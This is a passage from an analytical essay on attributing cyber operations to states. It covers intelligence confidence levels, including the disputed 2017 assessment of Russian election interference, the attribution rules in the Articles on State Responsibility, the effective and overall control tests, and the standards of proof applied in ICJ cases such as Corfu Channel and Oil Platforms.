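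The 69% is the probability of this particular story. The probability that Borland ordered the attack is somewhat higher, because if the four employees were innocent, somebody else may have wiped the registry on Borland's orders. An even chance of that would add half of the remaining 10%, or 5 points, and bring the total to about 74%. Evidence that bears directly on the conclusion can change the estimate much more. An authentic intercept of the order, for example, would raise the probabilities of the second and third steps together, and probably the first. Analysts therefore shouldn't treat the result of multiplication as final, but it is a useful check on an accusation built from a series of plausible steps.

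Confidence levels cannot be checked in this way. Neither the American directive nor the British guidance contains a rule for combining three judgments of moderate confidence into one, and it is hard to see what that rule would be without agreed definitions of the levels.

### The 2017 assessment of Russian election interference

The best-known public use of confidence levels concerns Russia's interference in the 2016 American presidential election. The US government made its first formal accusation on 7 October 2016, in a joint statement that gave no confidence level. *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* recounts that the statement declared the intelligence community "confident" that the Russian government was responsible for hacking the Democratic National Committee, but offered no evidence.

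In their declassified assessment of 6 January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered an influence campaign aimed at the 2016 US presidential election. They also had high confidence that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had passed stolen Democratic emails to WikiLeaks. All three agencies judged that Putin and his government "aspired to help" Donald Trump's chances of winning, but the CIA and the FBI had high confidence in that judgment, while the NSA had moderate confidence.

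None of the three agencies attached a likelihood term to that judgment, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the NSA thought it less likely than the CIA did, or equally likely but less well supported.

The CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) partly explains the NSA's lower confidence rating. The assessment's first draft said in a single finding that Russia aimed to undermine faith in American democracy, denigrate Hillary Clinton and help Trump. At a meeting on 19 December 2016, everyone accepted high confidence for the first two goals. The NSA and a few others objected to it for the third, citing the small number of sources, the lack of corroboration and "the possibility for an alternative judgment". The drafters then split the finding so that the agencies could rate the third goal separately. The NSA's single rating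 seems to have reflected both lower confidence, because the sourcing was thin, and lower probability, because another conclusion might be correct.

The CIA's reviewers sided with the NSA, concluding that moderate confidence fitted Directive 203 better. The assessment defined high confidence as generally meaning high-quality information from multiple sources, but this judgment relied on one highly classified report. The reviewers did not dispute that report's quality, but one of its key clauses was ambiguous, and a senior CIA officer remarked that "five people read it five ways". The assessment also left out some credible reporting that Putin was more ambivalent about who won.

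The reviewers also criticised the rushed schedule. The main authors had less than a week to write the assessment and less than two days to coordinate it formally with other agencies. Even so, the reviewers found the assessment defensible as a whole and much of its tradecraft robust. It drew on 173 intelligence reports, and its confidence statements were clearer than those in most such products.

The review is useful evidence on the rating, but it is not impartial. CIA director John Ratcliffe, a Trump appointee, commissioned it, and no other agency took part. The Senate Intelligence Committee, also under a Republican chairman, had examined the same split in 2020 and found the differing confidence levels justified. In July 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, declassified a report by Republican staff of the House Intelligence Committee that attacked the judgment about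 Putin's preference much more harshly than the review did.

Politicians on both sides then cited the parts of the CIA's review that suited them. According to The Japan Times, when Ratcliffe released the review, he did not mention that it backed the original conclusion, and wrote that Obama-era officials had "manipulated intelligence and silenced career professionals". But the officers who drafted the assessment had consistently told the reviewers that they did not feel pressured to reach particular conclusions.

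The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Memo on DNI and HPSCI report* goes too far in citing the same review as confirmation that the Steele dossier, a collection of unverified claims about Trump and Russia, played no role in the conclusions. The assessment's authors had strongly opposed including the dossier. Agency heads put a summary of it in an annex, with a disclaimer, but a reference to it also appeared among the supporting points for the disputed judgment. The reviewers thought this had compromised the judgment's integrity.

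DiResta (2025) noted in *Retconning 'Russiagate'* that the review concentrated on a single sentence of the assessment, which was about motive. The argument over the confidence rating did not concern the separate judgment that the GRU did the hacking. A lawyer would not need the motive to attribute the hacking to Russia, since the GRU is part of the Russian state. But a public that hears "the agencies disagreed about their confidence" is unlikely to distinguish the two judgments. Two senior CIA managers had foreseen something like this in December 2016, when they urged the agency's director to drop the sentence because they considered it weakly supported and unnecessary.

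### How often governments use this language in public

Most public accusations give neither a likelihood nor a confidence level. Rupp and Paulus compared 164 attributions made up to 2023 by the United States, Germany, Japan and Australia, and found such wording in only a few. The United States used it for who had carried out an operation, which tools were used, and whether the operation was still going on. Germany used it for the link between a hacking group and a foreign intelligence service. Japan once called it "highly likely" that the Chinese government was behind the group APT40. Australia used no explicit levels, only verbs such as "assess" and "confirm", although its former cyber ambassador had hinted that the government aimed for proof beyond a reasonable doubt before going public.

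Later statements have been just as uneven. In March 2024 the British government used two terms from the yardstick in one announcement. Its National Cyber Security Centre judged it "almost certain" that APT31, a Chinese state-affiliated group, had carried out reconnaissance against members of parliament, and "highly likely" that a Chinese state-affiliated entity had compromised the Electoral Commission's systems. Readers could see that the second case was weaker. In February 2025 the FBI stated that North Korea was responsible for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, without giving a level of certainty. When the Czech government blamed China that May for hacking its foreign ministry, it claimed a high degree of certainty, a phrase that belongs to neither scale.

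ODNI's 2018 guide to cyber attribution recommends stating a confidence level, and Rupp and Paulus suggest that doing so can show other states that the accuser has been careful. But a government that states 85% confidence also tells the accused state and any wavering allies that it sees about a one-in-seven chance of being wrong.

Officials may also feel that the decision to speak conveys certainty. According to SC Magazine's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*, Rob Joyce, then the NSA's cybersecurity director, said of White House accusations such as those over Sony Pictures and NotPetya, a destructive 2017 attack, "that's 100 percent" confidence. Analysts could not write that under Directive 203, because its scale stops at 99%. Joyce was probably describing the bar for a White House statement, which may well be very high. But listeners cannot check this, and an unqualified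 accusation looks the same whether the analysts behind it wrote "almost certain" or "likely".

### Why "high confidence" is not a legal standard

The 2018 guide defined confidence levels in language similar to legal standards of proof. Its definition of high confidence, "beyond a reasonable doubt with no reasonable alternative", includes the standard used in American criminal trials. Moderate confidence required "clear and convincing" evidence, an intermediate standard in American civil law. Low confidence meant that more than half of the evidence pointed one way, but significant gaps remained.

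These terms are borrowed and don't match the definitions in the 2017 assessment, which concern the quality and number of sources. Sophos' *Confidence assessment*, a security company's adaptation of ODNI's definitions, warns that high-confidence judgments are not facts or certainties and may be wrong. Governments that announce "high confidence" rarely explain which definition they mean.

Confidence levels differ from standards of proof in more than wording. A standard of proof sets how convincing the evidence must be before a court treats a fact as established, while a confidence level rates the grounds for an estimate, which may itself be modest. Under the 2017 definition, Arland's analysts could have high confidence that Borland was "likely" responsible, meaning a probability of perhaps 65%. That might be enough for a civil court that asks only whether something is more likely than not,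 but no criminal court should convict on it. Conversely, one authenticated recording of Borland's spy chief giving the order might persuade any judge but fall short of high confidence, because the definition generally calls for several sources.

Courts also have procedures that intelligence ratings lack. The accused state cannot question an agency's informant or call its own experts, and the agency that gathered the evidence also grades it. In 2016 the CIA and the NSA gave the same judgment different confidence levels, and both stood, whereas a court would have had to make one finding. Directive 203 does not apply to purely law-enforcement information. An FBI agent swearing an affidavit, like the one against Park Jin Hyok, has to show probable cause but does not need to use likelihood terms.

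Legal standards can also depend on how the accuser plans to respond. A Tallinn Paper summarised in ComplexDiscovery's *Who Did It?* proposes that states should need stronger proof for self-defence than for countermeasures. A confidence level does not depend on the response, so "moderate confidence" describes the same evidence whether Arland plans to expel three diplomats or disable Borland's servers.

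## The legal rules that make an act the state's own

Borland is legally responsible for wiping the land registry only if the facts fit one of eight rules, Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility, however sure Arland's analysts are about who did it. Each rule describes a relationship between a state and the person or body that acted (Centre for International Law, *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, 2001, an unofficial print of the text). Outside those relationships, the law does not treat what private people do as the state's act, even if the state benefits from it.

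Tallinn Manual 2.0 restates most of the articles for cyber operations in three rules.

| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Tallinn Manual 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | State organs, such as ministries, armies and intelligence services | Rule 15 |
| 5 | Other bodies that national law empowers to exercise governmental authority | Rule 15 |
| 6 | Organs that another state has lent to it | Rule 16 |
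| 7 | Organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or disobey orders | Commentary to Rule 15 |
| 8 | People acting on its instructions, or under its direction or control | Rule 17 |
| 9 | People who exercise public authority when the official authorities are absent | Commentary to Rule 15 |
| 10 | Insurgents who become the government or found a new state | None of the three |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts | Rule 17 |

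A footnote in Chen and colleagues cites Rule 16 for officials who exceed their authority, but that rule is about organs on loan.

### Officials, contractors and disobedience

Under Article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of the state, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a province. The GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, is clearly a state organ. The 2020 American indictment of six GRU officers described the hacking group Sandworm as part of the service, and if that is right, Russia is responsible for Sandworm's operations. But if one of the officers used his access to steal cryptocurrency for himself, the theft would not be Russia's act, because he would have been acting in a private capacity.

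Under Article 4, a group that acts in "complete dependence" on the state, as its mere instrument, counts as a state organ even if national law doesn't classify it as one. This might cover a team of officials and private security specialists whom a government assembles for a cyber emergency, if the government keeps complete control over their work. A unit that national law makes part of the army is an organ however much freedom its commander has, so it doesn't have to meet this test. In a study of Russia's cyber proxies, the London think tank Chatham House (2026) seems to require complete dependence of every hacking unit, which is too strict.

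A group's status can also change. The European Court of Human Rights held that armed separatists in eastern Ukraine became Russian organs once Russia formally brought them into its military hierarchy. Private hackers could become a state organ in the same way, so the date of the operation matters.

Article 5 covers bodies that are not organs of the state but do some of its work. It applies when national law has given the body public authority, the act is an exercise of that authority, and the body was acting officially. Suppose Borland's parliament puts a private security firm in charge of defending government networks, with the power to disable attacking servers. If the firm disables a hospital's server in Arland after mistaking it for an attacker's, the act counts as Borland's. Article 5 would not apply if the firm broke into an Arlandian competitor to copy its customer list, because that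 is ordinary commercial crime.

Lawyers have not settled what "governmental authority" includes, so many cases are less clear than these two. The first condition is a larger obstacle in cases of covert hacking, because a government that uses a private firm so it can deny involvement is unlikely to pass a law giving the firm public powers.

Article 6 covers organs that one state lends to another. If Arland's ally sends a military cyber unit to work under Arland's command and exercise Arland's authority, the unit's operations count as Arland's. If the unit helps Arland but still takes orders from its own government, its operations remain the ally's.

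Under Article 7, a state cannot disown an official's act because the official broke its rules. A military officer who uses official systems to shut down a foreign power grid without permission has still acted for the state. In a position paper reproduced in CCDCOE's *Attribution*, a collection of national views, Germany says the same of operations that only partly exceed orders.

But Article 7 applies only to organs and to bodies with public authority. If a government hires a company to look for weaknesses in the government's networks, and the employees use their access to attack another country, the attack isn't attributable to the government because it goes well beyond the job. If soldiers given the same job had done the same thing on duty, it probably would have been. Governments therefore have a legal reason to prefer contractors, as well as practical ones.

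### Collapsed governments, successful rebels and later adoption

Articles 9 and 10 rarely matter, though both could apply to cyber operations. Article 9 requires that private people exercise governmental authority, that the official authorities are absent or have stopped functioning, and that the circumstances call for somebody to act. If war destroys a country's cyber agencies and volunteer engineers take over the defence of its networks, their operations may count as the state's. The article doesn't apply if the agencies are still working and the volunteers think them too slow.

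Under Article 10, what a movement does during a rebellion counts as the state's own act if the movement later becomes the government. Suppose Borlandian rebels wipe a neighbour's customs database during a civil war. If they win and become the government, the wiping is Borland's act, even though the government at the time was fighting them. If they lose, Article 10 does not make Borland responsible. If a movement breaks away and founds a new state, the new state is responsible for what the movement did.

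Article 11 makes a state responsible for conduct that it "acknowledges and adopts" as its own. The leading case began in November 1979, when Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Ayatollah Khomeini had earlier urged young Iranians to step up their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the International Court of Justice held that this general call did not authorise the seizure. Khomeini then endorsed the occupation and declared that it would continue until the United States returned the shah. The Court held that the occupation was an act of the Iranian state from that point.

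In 2017, Vladimir Putin said it was theoretically possible that patriotic hackers had interfered in American elections, but he didn't claim their work for Russia. Chatham House thinks these remarks alone would probably not satisfy Article 11, but that an unequivocal endorsement of the hacking as part of a Russian state effort might have.

The Borlandian president's television announcement makes the law on how explicit a state has to be look more certain than it is. Chen and colleagues require a clear statement at the highest level of government, and say that approving of an operation or benefiting from it is not enough. Ireland's 2023 position is looser, saying that a state can take ownership of a cyber operation through support, approval "and/or acquiescence". Taken literally, that would count silence as adoption, which is hard to reconcile with the wording of the article. The Tallinn Manual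 also suggests that a state might adopt a private operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect the operation from attempts to stop it. This would require more than silence, but a state could do it without announcing anything.

A state may adopt conduct that it tried to prevent and deeply regretted, provided that it makes clear its intention to accept responsibility, according to a correction to the official commentary in the United Nations' *International Law Commission* (2001). It may also adopt only part of an operation, since the article applies "to the extent" of the adoption.

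### Are instructions, direction and control three tests?

Most disputes about proxies concern Article 8, which makes a state responsible for what people do on its instructions, or under its direction or control, even if they have no legal tie to it. The rule can cover a university department, a criminal gang or a lone hacker.

Lawyers often do not distinguish between the three terms. Kubo Mačák, one of the two lawyers who examined the Park case, argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* (2016) that they are separate tests and that meeting any one of them is enough.

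His best evidence is how the text changed. In 1974 Roberto Ago, then responsible for the Commission's draft, proposed to cover people "acting on behalf of" a state, by which he meant people the state had actually appointed to a task. In 1998 James Crawford, by then responsible for the draft, widened this to people acting on the state's instructions or under its "direction and control", because an express instruction to do something plainly unlawful is very hard to prove. The drafting committee then changed "and" to "or" so that the rule would not require both.

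There are reasonable arguments against giving instructions, direction and control three separate meanings. The official commentary calls the three terms alternatives but then treats direction and control as the same thing, as Crawford did in his later book. Another scholar pointed out that there is no comma between "direction" and "or control". Antonio Cassese, an international judge, instead paired instructions with direction and thought both meant giving orders.

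The change from "and" to "or" seems to me hard to explain if the drafters wanted a single test. It doesn't reveal what "direction" means, though, and courts have hardly discussed it. Mačák proposes the following division:

- **Instructions.** The state tells a subordinate to do something, perhaps only once. Ordering a university's IT department to flood a named foreign website with traffic would qualify. Urging unnamed patriots to go and hack the enemy would not. Vague instructions can be enough, and a state that gives them deliberately takes the risk of how others interpret them.
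- **Direction.** The state guides a subordinate over a period, without necessarily ordering each act. Threats or inducements, including money, may be evidence of the relationship. Merely sharing the state's aims is not enough.
- **Control.** The state has an actual hold over the operation. This is the closest of the three relationships, and the one that courts have argued about most.

His example of direction is Stuxnet. Outside programmers reportedly wrote pieces of it, probably without knowing what the pieces were for. Guidance over such a long project would be too continuous to count as one instruction, and perhaps too distant to count as control. I don't find the example entirely convincing, because a programmer who writes one module to order looks much like somebody following instructions. And if government officers assembled and released the finished program, the operation would be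 attributable to the state under Article 4, so Article 8 would not be needed.

Chen and colleagues also treat the three terms as distinct, but their support is not fully independent, because Mačák reviewed their report and they cite him throughout.

### Nicaragua, Tadić and Bosnia

The argument about control comes from three cases, none of them about computers.

In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and helped them with intelligence, targets and planning. Nicaragua asked the International Court of Justice to hold the United States responsible for abuses that the contras committed, including killings and kidnappings. The Court refused in 1986 because American help, however important, did not prove that the United States had directed or enforced those abuses, which the contras could have committed without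 its control. To be responsible, the United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses happened.

The United States still lost much of the case. The Court held it responsible for its own agents' acts, including laying mines in Nicaraguan ports, and found that arming and training the contras was itself unlawful. So a state can break the law by helping a group without becoming responsible for everything the group does.

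The second case was the criminal trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of crimes against Muslims and Croats in north-western Bosnia in 1992. Some of the charges depended on whether the war there was international. Yugoslavia had officially withdrawn its army that May, but it left behind a Bosnian Serb army with many of the same officers and kept paying their salaries. If Yugoslavia still controlled that army, Bosnia was fighting another state and those charges could stand.

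The trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal applied the test from the *Nicaragua* judgment and found too little state control. In 1999 the appeal judges, including Cassese, rejected that test for organised armed groups. They held that overall control was enough. The state had to support the group and help organise, coordinate or plan its military activities, but it did not have to control each operation. They kept a stricter requirement for individuals and unorganised groups.

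The International Court of Justice had to choose between the tests in 2007, when it decided Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The Court found that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide in July 1995, when they murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Belgrade had given the Bosnian Serbs substantial money and military support, and still paid some of their officers. But the Court was not satisfied that these forces were completely dependent on Belgrade, or that Belgrade had instructed or effectively controlled the killings. It therefore held that the genocide was not legally Serbia's act, although Serbia had broken its own duties to prevent and punish it.

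The Court gave several reasons for keeping effective control. The tribunal tried individuals, so it had not needed to decide when a state is responsible. Its looser test, overall control, might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international, but state responsibility could require a different degree of involvement. More fundamentally, the Court objected that a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and that overall control required so little connection between the state and the act that a state could be responsible for a massacre it had neither ordered nor controlled.

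Mačák agrees, and thinks there is no need to choose between the two tests. The rules for classifying an armed conflict belong to the law of war, while the rules for attributing an act to a state apply across international law. On this view, a looser test for classifying conflicts doesn't change the test for attribution, or vice versa.

Not everyone accepts such a clear separation. Chatham House writes that overall control is generally considered sufficient to hold a state responsible for breaches of the law of war, and the International Committee of the Red Cross also favours that test. But the Court said in 2007 that the attribution rules do not change with the kind of wrong unless states have clearly agreed a special rule, and that case concerned Srebrenica, which was closely connected to the law of war. Arland's lawyers would be unwise to rely on overall control if they expected their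 case to reach the same Court.

### Testing one proxy group

Effective control is a demanding standard. The state must be able to control how the operation begins, proceeds and ends, but it need not control each unlawful act committed along the way. Germany adds that the state does not need detailed insight into the technical side. In an example that Chen and colleagues take from the Tallinn Manual, a state would meet this standard if it secretly hired a software company to hide malicious code in a widely used program, oversaw the production, and made sure that the company delivered the program to the intended victims.

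Heron is an imaginary group of forty hackers in Borland's capital, with a leader and strict internal discipline. Borland's intelligence service pays the group every month and gives it malware, and Borland refuses every foreign request to arrest Heron's members. Heron decides on its own to wipe Arland's land registry.

Borland didn't control that operation, so the effective control test isn't met. The overall control test isn't met either, because Borland supplied plenty of support but took no part in organising or planning what Heron did. Each row below changes one fact in this original story, on the assumption, generous to Arland, that a disciplined group of hackers can count as an organised armed group.

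| Change | Effective control | Overall control |
|---|---|---|
| Borland stops paying Heron | Not met | Not met |
| Borland stops sheltering Heron | Not met | Not met |
| The service mentions that Arland would be a good target | Not met | Probably not met |
| The service regularly plans operations and chooses targets with Heron's leaders | Not met | Met |
| The service decides when the wiping starts, supervises it and can stop it | Met | Met |

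The tests lead to clearly different results in only one row, where Borland helps to plan Heron's work but leaves Heron to run the operation. A state could realistically use a proxy this way, so the difference matters. But replacing one test with the other would not help Arland in the original story.

The looser test would not help either if Heron were an open chat channel with no leader, whose members came and went. Borland's officers might still discuss targets there every day, but there would be no organised group for them to control.

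Other changes to the facts would settle attribution without any argument about control. If the service ordered Heron to wipe the registry, and Heron obeyed as its subordinate, the instruction would be enough to attribute the act to Borland. If Heron were so dependent on the service that it had no real autonomy, it would be an organ under Article 4. And if the president claimed the operation for Borland the next morning, Article 11 would apply, even though the service had known nothing about it.

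### Why money, shelter and encouragement are not enough

Under Article 8, the wiping of the registry counts as Borland's act only if Borland was in charge of it. Paying Heron, arming it, protecting it and cheering it on do not put Borland in charge, even though this can seem perverse.

Money and tools make an operation possible, but the recipient may still decide how to use them. The Netherlands says expressly that a financial contribution is not sufficient to make an operation the state's own. The United States could have threatened to withdraw its money from the contras, but the International Court of Justice treated that as potential control, which is different from actually controlling an operation.

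Sheltering criminals is even weaker evidence that their acts are the state's own. Every government has some power over people on its territory, so if that were enough, states would be responsible for nearly all the crime committed within their borders. Mačák discusses the Russian Business Network, a cybercrime group that reportedly enjoyed official patronage and special treatment for years. Even if true, those reports would not establish effective control. Chatham House likewise doubts that LockBit, a Russia-based ransomware business, would meet the Article 8 test, although that depends on facts that may change. A state that knowingly lets criminals use its territory may breach a separate duty, but that does not make the criminals' acts its own.

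Encouraging hackers does not make their acts the state's own, because encouragement does not make them subordinate to the state. During the 2007 attacks on Estonia, Russian agents were suspected of using chatrooms to incite patriotic hackers. If they did, Russia was responsible for what its agents wrote, but not for everything that readers then did. The messages themselves may have been lawful, because international law bans incitement only to particular wrongs, such as genocide. States could add cyber attacks to that list, and Mačák saw the agreements China made with Britain and the United States in 2015 as a possible first step.

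The rules on assistance also have a gap. Under Article 16, a state that knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act can be responsible for helping, but the Articles contain no general equivalent for helping a private group. It could therefore be easier to hold a state responsible for paying a friendly government to attack Arland than for paying Heron to do it, unless the payment to Heron breaches some other obligation, as American support for the contras did.

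### Should there be a looser rule for cyberspace?

Critics say the effective control test was designed for armed groups that needed tanks and heavy weapons. Those groups usually had to get them from a state, and the supply left traces. Hackers can rent ransomware cheaply without a state's help. Governments can also keep their dealings with a group just below the test's threshold, so that they benefit from an attack and can deny responsibility. Some scholars would therefore apply the overall control test to cyber operations instead. Peter Margulies would go further with a "virtual control" test, under which a state that funded or otherwise supported a group would have to prove that it was not responsible for the group's conduct.

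The drafting history somewhat supports these proposals, since the drafters steadily widened Article 8 between 1974 and 2001. The commentary also leaves courts some room to judge control case by case. Article 55 lets states create special rules that displace the general ones, so they could agree on one for cyberspace.

I think the point about cheap tools is weaker than it first appears. If hackers can buy what they need, a state has less influence over them, and an outsider has less reason to assume the state was behind the attack. The overall control test wouldn't cover such a group either, because it requires the state to provide support. It might cover a well-organised group that plans with an intelligence service, like the fourth version of Heron. Many hacker collectives lack both the structure and the chain of command that the Yugoslavia tribunal had in mind, and they may be connected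 to a government by ideology or a shared enemy.

A looser rule would also make it easier to turn mistaken accusations into legal claims. Arland could point to a grant and a few planning meetings, attribute Heron's attack to Borland, and disable Borlandian servers in response. If Heron had acted alone, Borland would suffer for something it had not decided to do, and might well retaliate. Under Margulies's test, Borland would also have to prove that it was not behind the attack, possibly by opening its intelligence files. These are good reasons for caution, though a country attacked every month by another state's well-funded proxy may find them less persuasive.

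Mačák accepts that effective control may be too strict for some cyber cases and suggests that an intermediate test might develop, but in 2016 he found no state practice to support one. Nine years later, Chen and colleagues similarly concluded that overall control could become a special rule for cyber operations if enough states acted on it and treated it as law, but that it was premature to say they had. Chatham House expects any change to take years, partly because states that benefit from the present rules have little reason to agree to it. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul have described the result of these rules as a "normative safe zone" for states that sponsor cyber operations. Several of the states that complain about proxies may themselves want to keep that zone.

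The published positions show little sign of change. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway expressly require effective control, and Ireland relies on the two International Court judgments that adopted it. Germany does not use the phrase but requires control over a specific operation or set of operations, which is close to the same test. Other governments have not committed to a specific test. The United States has referred to "a sufficient degree of control" and the United Kingdom to "the requisite degree", while Romania cites the case law of the International Court and of other tribunals, which disagree on the test.

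A special rule would need support from states, and those that have addressed the point most directly oppose relaxing the test. Brazil says the difficulty of tracing cyber operations must not become a reason to lower the threshold. Norway accepts that a state's control over hackers may be hard to establish, but says the problem is the evidence, not unclear law. These views come from a small group of four states, and the versions collected by CCDCOE run only to 2023.

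## How much proof international law asks for, and whether it must be shown

If the problem with proxies is evidence and not unclear law, as Norway says, Arland's lawyers need to know how much evidence is enough. Articles 4 to 11 of the Articles on State Responsibility set out what Arland has to prove about Borland, but not how convincingly. Chen and colleagues point out that the official commentary places evidence and proof "entirely outside the scope of the articles". According to CCDCOE, the court or tribunal hearing a case ordinarily decides such matters. But the International Court of Justice can only hear a dispute if both states have consented, and accusations about cyber operations hardly ever come before it.

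The burden of proof determines which side has to produce the evidence, and therefore which side loses if there isn't enough, while the standard of proof determines how much is enough. The Dutch government's position paper says that the "burden of proof" varies with the seriousness of the case, but it evidently means the standard.

The methods of proof are the same as in other disputes: documents, official statements, inquiries and expert testimony. Digital forensics matters more than usual, but often supports only a series of inferences. Chen and colleagues add that analysts who use AI tools to sort large amounts of data still have to justify each inference, which is difficult if nobody can explain or verify the tool's output.

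### Four standards of proof

Scholars generally distinguish four standards of proof. The table applies them to Arland's case against Borland, which Arland's analysts judged about 74% likely to be correct after combining all the steps.

| Standard | What the evidence must do | Arland's case at 74% |
|---|---|---|
| Prima facie evidence | Support a presumption that stands unless the other side rebuts it | Enough, until Borland answers |
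| Preponderance of evidence | Outweigh the evidence on the other side | Enough |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Make the claim highly probable | Probably not enough |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Leave no room for rational doubt | Not enough |

The last column is only a rough guide, because courts don't attach percentages to these standards. No single standard applies in every international court.

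### Three cases at the International Court of Justice

In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the International Court of Justice refused to presume that Albania knew about them merely because it controlled the waters, or to make Albania prove its innocence. But a victim usually cannot collect evidence on another state's territory, so the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences, as long as they left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts could hardly have missed a minelaying operation. The Court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and was responsible for failing to warn shipping.

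The case against North Korea over Park Jin Hyok's hacking relies on a similar inference from the government's close monitoring of internet use. But in the Corfu Channel case, the inference established only that Albania knew about the mines. Britain also suggested that Yugoslavia had laid them with Albania's connivance. The Court held that so grave a charge required a degree of certainty that Britain had not reached.

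Three weeks after the explosions, the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's consent and recovered mines. The Court held that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty, but still relied on the evidence it produced.

The *Oil Platforms* case concerned American attacks on Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988. The United States claimed self-defence because a missile had hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine had damaged an American warship. In 2003 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for both incidents. Other mines in the area carried serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, much as new malware may share code with older malware. The Court found this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and rejected the claim of self-defence. It did not say which standard of proof it was applying, and one of its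 judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised it for this.

The Court was more explicit in Bosnia's case against Serbia, decided in 2007. For charges of exceptional gravity, it required "fully conclusive" evidence both that genocide had taken place and that it was attributable to Serbia. Chen and colleagues consider this close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Serbia lost on the charges that it had failed to prevent and punish the genocide, for which the Court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

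None of these cases establishes which standard would apply in Arland's case over a wiped land registry. The charge is much less serious than genocide, so a court would probably not demand fully conclusive evidence. But *Oil Platforms* shows that a court may reject evidence that many governments would have found persuasive.

### The sliding scale

For cyber operations, most lawyers prefer a sliding scale to a single standard, so that the required proof rises with the stakes, but they differ on how to measure the stakes. Higgins and the Tallinn Manual look at the gravity of the breach. According to Chen and colleagues, the prevailing view looks at the severity of the planned response. The Netherlands considers both.

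The two versions often lead to the same answer, because a countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury. Arland may not respond to a trivial breach with a severe countermeasure, however good its evidence is. The versions give different answers when the breach is grave and the response is mild. Suppose Borland's hackers shut down a hospital in Arland and patients die, and Arland responds only by suspending an agreement to share fisheries data. Arland needs very strong proof if the standard depends on the gravity of the breach, but much less if it depends on the severity of the response.

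A graver breach calls for more proof because calling a state responsible for deaths does serious damage even if nothing follows. But if the standard depends only on the breach, a victim that has suffered more finds it harder to respond. Basing the standard on the response ties the proof to the harm that a mistake would do to an innocent state, which seems the better guide when Arland is deciding whether to act. A court asked to declare Borland responsible has more reason to consider the gravity of the charge.

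The Tallinn Manual applies a standard of reasonableness to states that act without a court. A state must act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances, considering how much information it has, how reliable, direct and specific that information is, and how important the right at stake is. The United States said much the same in 2016, adding that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts". The test is flexible, but it gives Arland's lawyers little help in deciding whether 74% is enough.

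### When a countermeasure hits the wrong state

Arland bears the risk of error if it disables Borland's servers and a third country turns out to have wiped the registry. Most of the Tallinn experts, though not all, as CCDCOE notes, thought Arland would have committed a wrongful act even if it had investigated carefully and reached a reasonable conclusion.

Jeremy Davis, who wrote the Tallinn Paper summarised by ComplexDiscovery, finds this rule hard to square with the law of self-defence. If a state uses military force in self-defence against what it believes was an armed attack, Davis writes, the law requires only that its attribution be reasonable and accepts that it may be wrong. The less dangerous response is therefore subject to the stricter rule. Davis says that states taking countermeasures are in essence held to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and proposes two new standards:

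- For countermeasures, a preponderance of the evidence.
- For self-defence, clear and convincing evidence.

This would put the standards in the order that the sliding scale suggests. But the present rule on countermeasures makes a state liable if it turns out to be wrong, whatever evidence it had when it acted, so it is not really a standard of proof. Arland could have evidence that would satisfy a criminal court and still be liable because a skilful forgery had misled it. The rule encourages Arland to collect more evidence but doesn't set how much it needs.

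Davis's lower standard would shift that harm to the accused. If governments took a hundred countermeasures, each based on evidence that the target was 60% likely to be guilty, about forty would hit innocent states. All forty would be lawful if meeting the standard excused the mistake. The law could soften this by excusing a state that made a reasonable mistake but requiring it to pay for the damage.

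There are also reasons to tolerate some mistakes. Countermeasures must be temporary and, as far as possible, reversible, so an error should do less harm than a mistaken military strike. Before acting, a state must normally call on the other side to stop, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, which gives an innocent government a chance to explain itself. In urgent cases, however, the victim may skip the warning, even though it has had the least time to investigate.

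The other half of Davis's comparison is also open to doubt. In *Oil Platforms*, the Court asked whether the United States had proved that Iran attacked it, not whether American commanders had reasonably believed so. It also called the requirement that force be necessary strict and objective. If the Court took the same approach to a mistaken attribution, a reasonable belief might not protect a state that used force against the wrong country. The law would then be strict about mistakes in both situations Davis compares, and Davis's standard for self-defence would relax the rule rather than tighten it.

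On countermeasures, the Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) says that a state "may" commit a wrongful act if it carries out its assessment "incorrectly". This could mean any assessment that reaches the wrong answer, or only a careless one. On the second reading, a careful government that was deceived would have an excuse.

### Does the accuser have to publish its evidence?

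According to the UN's 2015 report, signs that an operation came from a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. The report also says that accusations "should be substantiated", but this is only a recommendation, and it does not specify whether an accuser must substantiate them to the public, to the accused state or only to itself.

National positions answer the question in different ways:

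| State | How sure the accuser must be | What it must show |
|---|---|---|
| Germany (2021) | "A sufficient level of confidence" | No general duty to publish evidence, but states should give information and reasoning |
| Czech Republic (2024) | "A sufficient degree of certainty", though not absolute certainty | No duty to disclose, even to justify a countermeasure |
| Estonia (2019) | Reasonably sure, not absolutely certain | No duty stated |
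| Canada (2022) | No standard stated | No duty to give its reasons publicly |
| Brazil (2021) | The bar must not fall because tracing is difficult | Attributions "must be substantiated" |
| Russia (2021) | No standard stated | Technical evidence with any public accusation |
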